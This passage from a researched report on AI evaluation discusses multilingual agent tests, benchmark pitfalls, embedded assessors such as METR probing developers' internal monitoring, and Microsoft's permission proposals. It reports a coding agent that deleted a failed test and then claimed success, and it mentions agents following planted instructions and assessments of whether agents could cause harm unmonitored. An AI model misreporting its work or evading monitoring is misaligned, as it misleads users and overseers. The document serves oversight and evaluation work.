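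These rates are much lower than the 99% that models had reached in parts of an earlier exercise with conversations, but not every fail meant harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and in some tasks if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Two laboratories' pass rates are therefore comparable only if both defined a pass in the same way.

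Comparing languages was even harder. Both agents did better in Farsi than in English on harmless requests, including those with planted instructions. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Translation also broke some tools, for example when a name changed in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up.

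The judges' verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually too lenient, but both were stricter than people in Mandarin Chinese. A ranking of languages based on their scores would therefore partly reflect the judges' biases. People also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

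Small differences in pass rates meant little. Each model ran each task once per language, and with 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The Canadian and French appendices also give different figures for Model A's overall pass rate in English, 57% and 60% respectively.

In the other part of the exercise, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two more models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. Some attempts failed because of the testers' mistakes. The instructions for one task gave the file name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Many of these tasks were still solvable, but faults that affect one model more than another can distort a comparison on the same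 test.

Using identical settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. One model did worse when testers made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no more successes. Seah and colleagues recommend first trying different settings on a few tasks, and checking that every task is possible before attributing failures to the model.

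#### Could a standard make things worse?

A shared test can make a poor measure hard to replace. Once buyers or regulators ask for a particular score, developers have a reason to train for it, and nobody wants to give up a number that everyone recognises. Even without a legal requirement, developers kept reporting results on text datasets from 2020 and 2022 long after newer ones appeared. For agents, an official pass rate that counted refusals, accidents and broken tools together could do more harm than having none.

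Car safety shows that standards can change, but someone has to plan the changes. The body that maintains a test could give each version an expiry date, keep some tasks secret, and run the old and new versions on the same models for one round so that readers can compare the scores. It should also check whether good scores predict fewer errors in real use. If no body will maintain the test, a temporary benchmark is safer than a formal standard.

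A shared environment for business agents would also need scanned invoices and voice messages. The 2025 exercise varied the language of its tasks but gave them to the agents as text.

### Outside assessors with internal access

Some evidence exists only inside the company that builds the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss the monitoring and procedures around a model. The point about timing holds even though Apollo Research is preparing to do embedded evaluation itself and so stands to gain if others accept the argument.

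METR proposed a method in October 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three subjects for an assessor to examine:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents show, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour.
- **Control:** whether agents used inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Acceleration:** how much AI is speeding up the company's own development of more capable AI.

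An outsider with only a customer account can't answer these questions. Answering the first requires incident records and details of training, the second requires access to the monitoring systems, and the third requires evidence of how staff work.

Anthropic has begun to provide access of this kind. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

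Small teams have already found problems. METR reports that in March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results at OpenAI after three weeks' work by two people, one of them from the research group Redwood Research.

#### Who pays, and who decides what the public sees?

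METR accepts no payment for these assessments, although developers give it free access to models. It raised about $71 million in commitments from funders in the six months to August. By contrast, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

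Control over publication matters as much as money. METR's terms have varied:

- In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies gave access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that it had noted any redactions that mattered to its conclusions.
- For a lighter review in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied on a single internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.
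- In November, after an assessment with much deeper access, METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes what was missing where it could. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers.

Deeper access can leave readers with less evidence to check. They learn what METR concluded but have to trust its judgment for much of the reasoning behind that conclusion.

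Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

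The vulnerabilities METR found show that a team with these weaknesses can still discover things a developer missed, but the problem of authority remains. An assessor who depends on a company's invitation may hesitate to offend it, and the company can end the arrangement when it is most needed. A law could stop the company from withdrawing access by giving assessors a legal right to it, much as Canada's privacy commissioner had the power to investigate Grok. Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

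Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors need claims they can verify, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. This is a good reason not to treat an assessment as proof that a system is safe. Assessors can still establish simpler facts, such as how many incidents occurred and which agents nobody was monitoring, and publish as much of the evidence as possible.

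METR's proposal would benefit the invoice assistant only indirectly. It concerns catastrophic risks at leading developers, so it could expose a model's tendency to hide mistakes but would not count wrong payments. It also does little for people whose faces or voices are copied.

### Studies of the people in charge

Tests of the assistant alone can't show whether the bookkeeper notices its mistakes, and an agent's own reports can hide them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Such records show what the agent told the user, but measuring how many users believed it would require a separate study.

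In such a study, researchers could hide known errors among ordinary approval requests, block the faulty payments, and compare two designs of the approval screen. To tell a detection rate of 90% from one of 80%, they would need about 200 hidden errors for each design. If only one request in 50 contains an error, so that people don't become unusually alert, each design needs 10,000 requests, or about 83 hours of work at 30 seconds per request. A large company could spread this over normal working days, while a small one would have to rely on published results. The study would need more requests if only a few bookkeepers took part, because one careless person could then distort the result.

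The product may well change before the researchers publish. But people's habits probably change more slowly than models do, so a finding that bookkeepers stop reading after 40 correct requests could remain useful through several upgrades. Researchers would need to check it again if a new model made rarer or more convincing mistakes. Losing employees' trust may be a larger obstacle, since many people dislike secret tests at work. Researchers can tell staff that some requests will be tests without revealing which ones.

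### Measure less and restrict more?

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes more testing and firmer limits. It calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, alongside tests by developers and independent assessors. Governments would also agree on evidence standards and evaluators' qualifications, so that one country could accept another's results. Some governments already test models, as the UK did with Astra. Making these tests compulsory would stop developers from opting out, but governments would need more expert staff and secure computers.

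Microsoft proposes that each agent should have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Software outside the model would enforce the limits and keep records that others can verify. The most consequential systems would also have a tested emergency brake under outside control.

Microsoft sells AI agents, cloud computing, and software that manages identities and permissions, so customers might follow this advice by buying more of its products. Compulsory tests with high fixed costs would also burden a small competitor more than Microsoft. Neither fact makes the advice wrong, and Singapore's framework also recommends separate identities and narrow permissions. Governments can reduce the conflict of interest by specifying what the controls must achieve and letting companies choose whose software to use.

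Narrow permissions are also a good use of a small company's time. Suppose it has 20 hours to spend on safety. It could prepare and run 300 test invoices, but even if the system handled every one correctly, its true error rate could still be 1%. Or the company could cap payments, restrict email to known addresses, and require a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. These limits still apply after the developer replaces the model, so the company should set them first.

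Setting limits on an agent is not enough. Someone has to check that the limits work together, as the supplier-record example showed, and an agent with too few permissions is useless. An agent could also overpay a known supplier by €6,000 and stay within a €20,000 payment limit, so only testing or careful checking would catch the error.

Limiting tools does even less to prevent harm from generated images and voices, because the output itself does the harm. The developer of an image generator has to measure how often forbidden images get past its filters. If a fraudster uses someone else's software to clone a supplier's voice, the company being targeted can't control that software's permissions.
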